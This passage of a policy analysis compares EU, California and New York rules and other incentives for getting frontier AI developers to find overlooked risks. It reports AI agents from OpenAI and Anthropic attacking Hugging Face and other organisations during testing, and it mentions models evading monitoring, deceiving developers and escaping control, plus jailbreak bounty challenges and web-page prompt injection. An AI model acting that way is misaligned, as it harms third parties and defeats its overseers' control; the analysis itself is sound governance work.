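Enforcement began a year after the duties did. The Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A provider that breaks the rules intentionally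 or negligently faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101) — Penalties*. Because the article covers negligence, the Commission can fine a developer that should have found a danger and didn't.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one group of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

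Nobody has settled whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. Most of its duties apply to models on the European market, and it exempts some research. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that an exception for purely internal uses doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. The code also calls for assessing a model during development as well as after release. The legal study *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out the arguments both ways and calls the question open.

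A real case may soon test such a requirement. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and Anthropic has disclosed that its own models broke into three organisations in the same way. The Greek news site Newsit, citing Bloomberg, reports in *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* that the European Commission plans to formally investigate both companies, possibly starting in December 2026 or January 2027. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission has confirmed only that it asked the companies for information and is studying their replies.

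### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and follow a plan, called a frontier AI framework, for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part.

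Unlike the European code, the law has no process for finding further kinds of risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

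Those categories are broad enough to include some dangers nobody has thought of yet, such as a new way for a model to escape control. But much of what developers neglect falls outside them. Dependence on chatbots does, because it harms people gradually rather than in one incident. Trading agents that crashed a market probably would too, because they need not commit a crime or escape anyone's control. Even if they did either, a loss in share value doesn't count as property damage under the law.

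The list will also be slow to change. The law requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but not the definition of "catastrophic risk".

California's law is clearer than the EU's about internal use. The company must explain in its published plan how it manages catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around its monitoring. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request, which spares the company some embarrassment over a bad result but also prevents outside researchers from checking the work.

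Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Most kinds of incident count only if somebody is hurt or a catastrophe occurs. As far as anyone has reported, the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. It would therefore count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The deception would also need to have happened outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and to have shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under the European code, by contrast, developers should learn from near misses.

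### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law, which the legislature rewrote in March 2026 to resemble California's, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, so it has the same gaps. It also covers internal use through the published plan and regular summaries to the state. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and they need the state's agreement to send summaries less often than every three months.

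New York's rules may be easier to extend than California's. New York's financial regulator can write further rules, a power that the agency in charge of California's law lacks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). From 2028, the regulator's new AI office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with any recommended changes to the law. The regulator can't change the law's definition of catastrophic risk, but it could ask for more detail on how developers search for the risks that the definition covers.

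President Trump has ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the law firm warns that these two state laws could be prime targets. Congress has not passed an equivalent law, and the accord that developers signed with the White House in September 2026 is voluntary.

### How large the fines are

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A California Assembly analysis lists the reduction from $10 million among the bill's amendments, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's reductions from $10 million and $30 million.

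The table compares the largest fines with a year's revenue. The first row shows the revenue at which the two states begin to treat a developer as large. OpenAI's revenue is an approximate figure for 2025 from news reports. The figure for Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is the revenue the company reported for 2024.

| Yearly revenue | European Union | California, per violation | New York, per later violation |
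|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | €15 million (just over 3%) | $1 million (0.2%) | $3 million (0.6%) |
| $13 billion (OpenAI) | $390 million (3%) | $1 million (0.008%) | $3 million (0.02%) |
| $350 billion (Alphabet) | $10.5 billion (3%) | $1 million (0.0003%) | $3 million (0.0009%) |

Alphabet takes in $1 million about every 90 seconds. In the worked example, a developer would test only if the fine exceeded $4 million, even if the regulator caught every developer that didn't test. Neither state's fine for a single violation is that large. The European maximum for OpenAI would be large enough even if the Commission caught only one offender in 50.

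This comparison slightly overstates the threat from the European rules, since the Commission has not yet fined any developer under them and might choose a much smaller sum. It also slightly understates the threat from the state laws, because a developer could commit several violations at once, and a lawsuit by the attorney general would bring bad publicity and perhaps private lawsuits.

A more basic problem with the American fines is that they punish a developer for skipping a test only if its own plan promised that test. A large developer in either state can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its plan. A company that promises 20 tests and runs 18 may therefore owe a fine, while one that promises five and runs five has not broken the law, provided that its plan still covers the required topics. The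 easiest way to avoid a fine may be to write a vaguer plan.

### Anthropic's proposed bill

Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would rely less on developers to examine themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes the draft, which Politico first reported. An independent evaluator registered with the US Department of Commerce would periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluator, as long as the payment didn't affect the evaluator's independence.

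The evaluator would look for a risk that a model could kill or injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. If it found that such an event might be imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the model's release. No other federal agency could order a developer to stop releasing a model.

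The main advantage is that someone other than the developer searches for risks. A developer that would rather not know about a hazard could not avoid the examination by leaving a test out of its plan. A delayed release is also a much larger penalty than a $1 million fine, because a leading company could lose far more than that in sales.

But the bill has the same kind of closed list as the state laws, with nearly the same threshold, so evaluators would have no duty to look for anything else. Halting a release would also do little about a model that a company used only internally. A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator may prefer one known for finding nothing. The independence requirement addresses this in principle, but a regulator could more easily check who paid an evaluator than whether the evaluator had searched thoroughly.

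The proposals would let a court block a release, which is a stronger sanction than any in California's or New York's law. Critics may still suspect that a company that helps write its own rules will make them lenient, and the provision that stops other agencies from blocking a release would certainly suit developers. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies".

### Making firms write their own plans

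The European code and the two state laws each require a developer to study its own risks, write a plan and follow it, without specifying exactly which safeguards to build. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, examined this approach in other industries and explained when it makes sense.

A government can dictate a company's method, for example by ordering a factory to fit a particular filter. This works well if companies are similar enough for one solution to suit them all. It can instead dictate the result, for example by limiting how much pollution leaves the chimney, which works well if inspectors can measure that result. Or it can intervene earlier, at the planning stage, and leave the company to choose the method and, often, the target. Planning rules are most useful when companies differ and inspectors can't easily measure the result.

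Food safety is one example. Inspectors can't test every fish for bacteria, and a cannery has different hazards from a smokehouse. American rules therefore require seafood processors to examine each step of their own production, identify where contamination could enter, set a control at each critical point and keep records that inspectors can read.

Frontier AI fits the description. A regulator can't measure how well a developer prevents catastrophes by counting them, and a method that suits one model may be useless for the next. The developer also knows far more about its systems than regulators do. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that planning rules work best when a company's interests are close to the public's. Where they diverge, the government has to check both the plans and how companies carry them out. A seafood processor loses customers if its fish makes them ill, but an AI developer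 may lose nothing if the harm falls on people who aren't its customers or if nobody can trace it.

### Evidence from pollution-prevention plans

The best-known test of this approach comes from American factories. During the 1990s, 14 states had laws that required factories using toxic chemicals to review their production and write plans to use or release less of them, but generally didn't require the factories to carry out those plans. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied whether the laws had any effect.

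Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, using the figures they must report each year to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database. Releases were falling across the country, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the laws' effect. Because states had adopted the planning laws at different times, Bennear could instead compare the change at plants under a law with the change at plants elsewhere.

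Plants under a planning law cut their releases by about 30% more than other plants. They were also more likely to change their production to create less waste. But Bennear found a clear effect only for about the first six years after a state adopted its law.

A 30% reduction is large for laws that mostly required paperwork. The most likely explanation is that planning made managers notice cheap improvements they had overlooked. That would also explain why the effect faded, since a plant can make its easiest improvements only once. However, the study relied on plants' own reports of their releases, and states that passed such laws may have differed from other states in ways the comparison didn't account for.

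The result is partly encouraging for AI, because it suggests that requiring companies to look for risks can change what they do even if they aren't required to act on what they find. But the factories already knew which chemicals were on the government's list. They found new ways to reduce a known danger, and often saved money on materials by doing so. An AI developer that searches for unknown hazards will more often find problems that cost money to fix. The six-year limit may matter less for AI, because each new model brings new risks to find, whereas a factory may run the same process for decades.

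### Whether plans change anything

The most common objection is that companies will write impressive plans and carry on as before. Strauss and colleagues found an example of how this could happen in system cards that acknowledged the risk of persuasion but described no safeguard against it.

Bennear's study is the best reply, since the plans there worked on average even though plants could have ignored them. The AI laws are also stricter about following plans. A large developer that breaks its own plan violates the law in California and New York. Under the EU's code, a developer must reassess its plan at least once a year after releasing a model and record any failure to follow it.

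These provisions do more about a company that ignores its plan than about one whose plan was weak from the start. The European rules deal with weak plans better, because following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, and the AI Office can still object if a developer's search was superficial. Californian officials can ask whether the plan covers the ten topics in the law, but SB 53 sets no standard for how thorough the plan must be.

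### Whether lists become ceilings

If the law lists the risks a developer must search for, the developer knows what an inspector will ask about. A safety team with time for six investigations will start with the four risks the law names, and may spend the other two investigations on whatever worries customers. The list could even take staff away from work on other dangers. The bicycle-brake rule that Polinsky and Shavell criticise is a small example of the same problem.

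Regulators can require an open-ended search in addition to the list, as the EU does. They can also let the standard rise without new legislation. The European code calls for methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. If a university invents a good test for collusion between agents next year, developers may have to use it even if the code hasn't been amended.

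Whether this works will depend on enforcement. An official can easily show that a developer failed to assess a listed risk. To fine a developer over an unlisted one, the Commission would have to show that a competent search would have found the danger and that the danger met all the conditions for a systemic risk. Developers know this, and will probably spend most of their effort on the four listed risks unless the AI Office questions them about others.

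Still, a closed list is better than none. One of the four risks on the European list is loss of control, which a company might have little commercial reason to study but must examine every time it releases a major model.

### Whether regulators know enough

A regulator can't tell a thorough search from a superficial one unless it understands the subject. Developers have better information and larger teams, and can pay much higher salaries. Their models may also change faster than officials can learn about them.

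The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter shared this worry. In the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had found its staff excellent but too few and too busy with urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to watch where the technology was heading, and they asked for a separate team to do that. In July 2026 the AI Office was adding 38 people, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can compete for talent, hiring experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying well above normal government rates and recruiting quickly.

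Planning rules also reduce how much a regulator needs to know. An official who couldn't have invented a test may still notice that one developer runs it and four don't, and can ask the four why. Developers don't see their competitors' confidential reports, so the regulator may know more than any of them about which tests the industry runs. The drafters expected the EU's rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, few enough for a small team to compare in detail.

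Officials cannot use such comparisons to find a danger that every developer has missed. They would need ideas of their own or from outside researchers. When developers draw up their lists of risks, the code requires them to take account of relevant information from the AI Office. An official who learned of a neglected danger could therefore alert every company that had signed the code, without waiting for a new law.

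## Rewarding developers, researchers and employees who find risks

An official can warn developers about a neglected danger only if somebody has found and reported it. Fines and lawsuits can discourage this, because whoever finds a hazard may suffer for it. A developer may have to delay a product and hand its notes to a plaintiff. An outside researcher may lose access to the model, and an employee may lose a job. Paying people for these discoveries can bring out information that they would hide for fear of a penalty.

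*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) gives two more arguments for rewards. The political argument is that rewards don't slow American companies down, which policymakers want to avoid because they see AI as a race with China. The other is that nobody yet knows enough to write good safety mandates. Research that the government pays for now could supply the standards that regulators later enforce, or that courts use to decide what counts as reasonable care. The second argument matters more for overlooked risks, because a regulator can't require a test that nobody has invented.

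### Tax credits for safety research

AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe, according to *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026). The paper proposes using the tax code to narrow the gap. Developers would get a credit for safety research, and customers would get a tax break for buying secure products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. Narotzki, who reviewed an earlier draft, lists spending that would qualify, including research on alignment, resistance to hostile inputs and ways of interpreting models.

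The safety credit is modeled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Arbel points out that these companies already had plenty of money. The orphan drug credit changed where they spent additional money, and the safety credit could similarly influence which team a research director gives the next cluster of chips.

The evidence on orphan drugs is only partly encouraging. Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, found that the Orphan Drug Act led to a significant and lasting increase in new clinical trials for the more common of the rare diseases. The effect was more limited for the rarest ones. Yin argues that this is because a tax credit lowers the cost of research but doesn't increase what the product earns. The AI risks that developers neglect most are probably like the rarest diseases, in that studying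 them earns little. Research on chatbot dependence, for example, may lead a company to sell less of its product.

The most common objection is that taxpayers would pay for work that companies would do anyway. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation tries to avoid this in its *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), which proposes a 25% tax credit for developers that spend more on safety and security research than they did the year before. Developers would also have to publish their findings, with some exceptions for security, and keep a public plan for managing risks.

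Suppose a developer raises its safety budget from $100 million to $140 million. A 25% credit on the whole budget would cost the government $35 million, most of it for work the developer was already doing. A 25% credit on the increase alone would cost $10 million. But if the increase is measured from the previous year's budget, a developer whose budget keeps growing has little reason to spend more, because each extra $1 million earns it $250,000 this year and reduces next year's credit by $250,000. A fixed baseline, such as the developer's average budget over the three years before the credit began, would avoid this problem.

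If the credit instead applied to the whole budget once the budget exceeded the baseline, a developer could raise its budget from $100 million to $101 million and collect more than $25 million. It might not even need to spend the extra $1 million, because it could relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. China has had this problem with a tax cut for firms whose research spending passed a threshold. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that relabelled expenses made up 24.2% of the research spending that firms reported.

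Relabelling would be easy in AI because much safety research, such as training on human feedback, also improves products. Arbel replies that developers already invest as much as they want in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would not be worth the damage to their reputations. Arbel's reply reasonably addresses the fear that the credit would speed up the race, but not the fear of waste, since a company can claim the credit for work it has already planned without diverting anything.

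A credit would also have to be fairly large to get a developer to look for an unknown hazard, because it must offset the cost of the fix as well as the test. In the worked example, a 25% credit on both would cut the average cost from $4 million to $3 million. That is still too much for a developer that risks nothing by not testing. But the credit would almost be enough for a strictly liable developer that could pay only $300 million, so tax credits work better alongside liability than as a replacement for it.

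For tests that rivals can copy, the credit would have to be even larger. In the earlier example, each of five developers would save $4 million if one of them spent $10 million on developing a test. A 25% credit would leave a cost of $7.5 million, so they would all keep waiting. One of them would develop the test only if the credit exceeded 60%. Arbel also suggests letting developers patent safety methods, as long as they license them to everyone at a fair price. If the four rivals each paid $2 million for a licence, the inventor would gain $12 million from its $10 million test, including the $4 million it saves. However, a rival could run a copied test in private without the inventor finding out.

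### Protection from lawsuits for certified developers

A government can also reward developers without spending public money, by protecting them from lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for developers that meet stated conditions. The government would license private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers that chose to take part and earned a certificate could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing their models.

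Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. Someone defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company, because liability for a technology with so many uses would make its provider responsible for much of what people do. Ball also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards for AI, case by case and in no particular order.

The protection wouldn't cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so OpenAI could still have been sued over the attack on Hugging Face.

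A safe harbour can give a developer a financial reason to search for risks when liability alone doesn't. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits over misuse to cost it $6 million. If a certificate would end those lawsuits, and the certifier requires the test in the worked example, the developer spends $4 million on testing and fixing and saves $2 million overall. It also has less to fear from its own records, since victims of misuse can't use them to win damages. However, those victims go without $6 million in compensation.

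This only works if developers face a real risk of being held liable in court. The essay *How Should AI Liability Work?* argues that they soon will. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes how American software companies long avoided most injury claims through contracts in which customers accept the product as it is. Courts have begun to allow exceptions, including in a case over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was driving.

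### What happened to California's SB 813

A California bill, SB 813, shows how hard it is to get such protection through a legislature. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers. The first version went further than Ball's framework. If an AI product was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, nobody could win damages from the developer or from a business using it, except for intentional misconduct.

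The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, objected to the bill using the example of a hypothetical company that buys a certified system for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, and the family can't sue anyone. The committee thought certified developers would do the minimum needed to keep their certificates. It also thought businesses using the product would have a reason not to examine its dangers, because knowing about them might make an accident look intentional.

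That last objection is especially serious for overlooked risks, since no certifier can think of everything. If the certifier in the worked example doesn't require the test, a developer with full immunity has no reason to run it. Without that immunity, a court would ask afterwards what the developer should have looked for, not just whether it passed the certifier's tests.

Supporters of SB 813 answered that independent experts could update their standards faster than a government agency could. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, also agreed to weaken the protection. A certificate would create only a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could overturn with evidence. Developers would then keep some of their incentive to look for risks. If half the victims in the worked example could still win, a developer that skipped the test would expect to pay $5 million,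 more than the $4 million cost of testing and fixing. Ball would also accept a presumption, or full protection only for harm below a threshold such as $500 million in property damage, but expects some developers would then stay out of the scheme.

SB 813 became law in September 2026 with no protection from lawsuits. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators had dropped the presumption from the bill. The law requires a state agency to take steps by 1 January 2028 towards selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI systems. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the framework is voluntary. Developers that take part may gain customers' trust, but the state no longer offers them anything in return.

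### Competition among private regulators

Ball's framework borrows from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a more ambitious proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their proposal, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators that can deliver them. Every developer must hire one of these regulators but can choose which one. The regulators can set requirements and impose fines.

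Hadfield and Clark illustrate this with biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts would license only companies whose work gave high confidence that a model wouldn't help terrorists make a dangerous toxin. The panel would keep checking the licensed companies and make its criteria more precise as the science improved.

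A compulsory market would reward the people who invent better tests. Investors now put billions into making AI more capable because they expect to profit, and this market would let them profit from making it safer. Engineers could leave a developer, start a company and sell what they had learned about the developer's blind spots. Hadfield and Clark argue that such people would have a reason to notice problems that both developers and officials would rather ignore.

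But a private regulator has to please the companies it regulates, and they may prefer a regulator that finds no problems. As a warning, Hadfield and Clark cite credit-rating agencies, which had legal protection from the consequences of their mistakes and no formal government supervision before the 2008 financial crisis. They also cite the US aviation regulator, which had too little money to supervise the safety work it had delegated in the period before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

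Their main answer is for the government to take away the licence of any regulator that failed to deliver. Officials would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and the regulators would have a reason to expose one another's cheating. Ball adds a harsher penalty, under which every developer a certifier had approved would lose its protection from lawsuits if the certifier lost its licence, even if the developer had done nothing wrong. Developers would then have a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lenient. But the threat may be too severe to be believable, because an official might hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits over one bad audit.

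*Both eyes open* (2023) models a regulatory market, in which the government pays private regulators, and warns against paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Developers would learn to behave well around a thorough regulator, which would then catch little, earn little and stop investing in better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money from any that miss something they should have caught. This is promising for overlooked risks because it penalises regulators for failing to search, though somebody still has to discover what they missed.

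This would be difficult to try in frontier AI, which has few developers. Hadfield and Clark accept that an industry with only two or three companies can't support several competing regulators. A more serious problem is that the regulators compete on cost while the government defines the results they must achieve. A company licensed to test for biological weapons earns nothing by discovering that the same model makes its users dependent, unless the government adds dependence to the results it requires.

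### Bounties for outside researchers

Software companies have long paid bounties to outsiders who report security flaws. AI developers now do the same for some safety problems. A company pays only when someone finds a problem, so it can draw on hundreds of people without hiring them.

In one of the largest trials, Anthropic invited the public in February 2025 to break a safeguard that stops its model Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants had to get past eight levels using jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model in a week. Four teams won a total of $55,000, and one found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on every level. The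 prizes came to about $160 per participant, far less than Anthropic would have paid its own staff for the same work.

The table shows the top rewards in the main programmes.

| Programme | What the researcher must find | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | A new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as weapons | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A universal jailbreak of an unreleased safeguard | $25,000 |
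| Anthropic, standing programme | A universal jailbreak that gets answers to set biological questions | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | One prompt that gets answers to ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, 2026 | One prompt that gets answers to five biological questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, safety programme | Repeatable, serious flaws, mainly in AI agents | $7,500 |

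Almost all of these programmes pay people to defeat safeguards that the developer has built against dangers it already knows about. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes its purpose as finding universal jailbreaks and checking how well the company's safeguards and monitoring work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers the model in only one of the company's products. This work is useful for managing known risks, but a researcher who discovers a danger that the company has never considered usually can't claim a reward.

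OpenAI's safety programme comes closest to paying for such discoveries. It accepts reports of serious risks that aren't ordinary security flaws, such as text on a web page that takes control of a user's AI agent. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a report earns the top reward only if it also recommends steps to fix the problem. For flaws outside the listed categories, OpenAI may pay case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher who showed that months of conversation left people dependent on ChatGPT would probably not qualify, because no single change would fix the problem. The same goes for a problem that arises only when several companies' agents interact.

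The payments are also small for the work involved. A researcher with a 1% chance of winning $25,000 would earn $250 on average, which won't pay for a week's work. Many people take part for the challenge or to build a reputation, but they are likely to choose problems they can solve quickly.

Secrecy in bug bounty programmes limits how much other companies and the public benefit from them. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that Anthropic's programme and OpenAI's biological programmes admit people only by application or invitation and require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. There is good reason for secrecy when the finding is a way to get a model's help with a weapon. But a method that works on one company's model may also work on another's, and a researcher who has signed an agreement may not be able to warn the second company.

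### Legal protection and shared reports

Many researchers would look for flaws without a bounty if they didn't risk punishment. Developers' terms of service often forbid what testers have to do, such as trying to produce harmful output, and a company can close a tester's account or threaten to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they worked in good faith and followed normal rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies decide who counts as a genuine researcher.

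These promises would place little burden on developers and would let outsiders choose what to investigate, whereas bounties leave that choice with the company. But someone trying to build a weapon can claim to be a researcher, and the company can't easily tell the difference from the prompts alone. Approval by an independent body helps, though it also slows down testers without university backing.

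*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) addressed what should happen after someone finds a flaw, a term it used to include problems that aren't security holes. It proposed a standard reporting form, programmes at each developer that accept a wide range of reports and protect the people who send them, and a shared system for passing reports on to everyone affected. The shared system could be especially useful for overlooked risks, because if a tester finds that one model gives dangerous medical advice in a certain situation, other developers learn to check for it too.

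Developers have since adopted parts of this. OpenAI now has a public channel for safety problems that aren't security flaws, and Anthropic wants its bounty programme to be the main legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks. But both companies still decide for themselves which reports are in scope. The narrow bounties and the non-disclosure agreements fit poorly with the broad, shared reporting that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

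### Awards for whistleblowers

Outsiders can test only what a developer lets them use. Employees may know about a bad result that the company never disclosed, or a test that managers cancelled, but reporting it could end their careers.

The best-known attempt to make up for this is the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress created in 2010. If a person's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays that person 10% to 30% of the money it collects. The largest known award, made in 2023, was $279 million.

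Research on other kinds of misconduct suggests that financial rewards encourage people to come forward. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 cases at large American companies. In health care, where employees who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, employees brought 41% of the frauds to light, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

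The SEC's programme may also prevent fraud. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared companies that the programme newly exposed to whistleblowers with companies already exposed under state laws, and estimated that the programme made accounting fraud 12–22% less likely. However, researchers can count only the frauds that somebody discovers.

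The SEC's whistleblower award programme covers violations of securities law, so it applies to AI developers mainly when they mislead investors. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's employment agreements made staff give up their right to an award.

Laws on AI safety protect whistleblowers without paying them. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers who can act on the problem. A large developer must also set up an anonymous internal channel for reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates on its response. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address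 the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on other laws.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover employees and contractors throughout the industry. It would protect those who report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Someone fired for making such a report could get their job back, along with double the lost pay. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

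### Omissions that break no rule

Adding SEC-style awards to the AI laws would be simple, but each award would be a share of the fine, so a small fine would produce a small award or none. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation would not meet the SEC's threshold for an award, so the employee would get nothing. New York's $3 million maximum for a later violation would produce an award of $300,000 to $900,000, which may not make up for a lost career at a company that pays its researchers very well. The largest fine OpenAI could face in Europe, about $390 million, would produce an award of $39 million to $117 million.

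Even a large award does nothing when the company has not broken a rule. An employee may believe that one more test would reveal a serious danger, but if the developer's published plan never promised that test, neither California nor New York can fine the developer for skipping it, so there is no money to share. Awards work best for fraud because somebody inside the company knows about it and is hiding it, whereas nobody there may know about an overlooked risk.

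Awards could even make a developer search less for risks. If a company expects its employees to report bad results for money, it has another reason to avoid tests that might produce them, as in Lee's analysis of leaks. A duty to test would mean the company could not legitimately skip those tests, and awards would help enforce the duty by paying employees to report faked or skipped tests.

Awards could cover more cases under the European rules, because the Commission can fine a developer that negligently failed to look for a systemic risk. An employee who could show that managers had rejected an obvious test would have a violation to report. Protection from dismissal can cover more reports than awards can, since Grassley's bill can protect an employee even when no rule has been broken. But when there is no violation, both that bill and SB 53 require the danger to be specific, and an employee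 who only suspects an untested danger may not be able to describe it precisely enough until somebody has run the test.

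## Relying on reputation, customers and public ratings

Some economists doubt that governments need to add penalties. A company whose product hurts people can lose customers, staff and investors even if no court or regulator gets involved. If the threat of those losses is strong enough, new laws may add legal costs without making products much safer.

### The case against more penalties

Polinsky and Shavell made this argument about lawsuits by injured customers in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They begin with evidence that dangerous products lose customers. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from taking contaminated capsules. Odwalla lost 90% of its juice sales in 1996 after bacteria in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Safety can also raise sales. Volvo charges more for its cars, apparently because they do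 well in crash tests.

If customers and regulators already keep products safe, lawsuits should add little safety, and the studies that Polinsky and Shavell review fit that prediction. American makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate didn't fall any faster. Lawsuits over a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year to 217. The vaccine stayed the same, but its price rose twentyfold and more than a million fewer preschool children received it. In five case studies of vehicle safety, including the exploding fuel tanks of the Ford Pinto, manufacturers acted mainly because they feared for their reputations and felt pressure from regulators. Lawsuits also cost the two sides about a dollar in legal and administrative expenses for each dollar a victim receives.

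Much of this seems to apply to frontier AI. The best-known chatbots are among the most widely used products in the world, so journalists report their failures quickly. Business customers can often switch to a rival's model. Developers also compete for a small number of skilled researchers, some of whom would rather not work for a reckless company.

Reputation can even lead a developer to look for hazards it doesn't know about. In the worked example, an untested model has a 1% chance of causing an accident. If an accident would cost the developer $600 million in lost business, not testing would cost it $6 million on average. Testing and fixing would cost $4 million, so the developer would test without any new law.

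### Where reputation is weak

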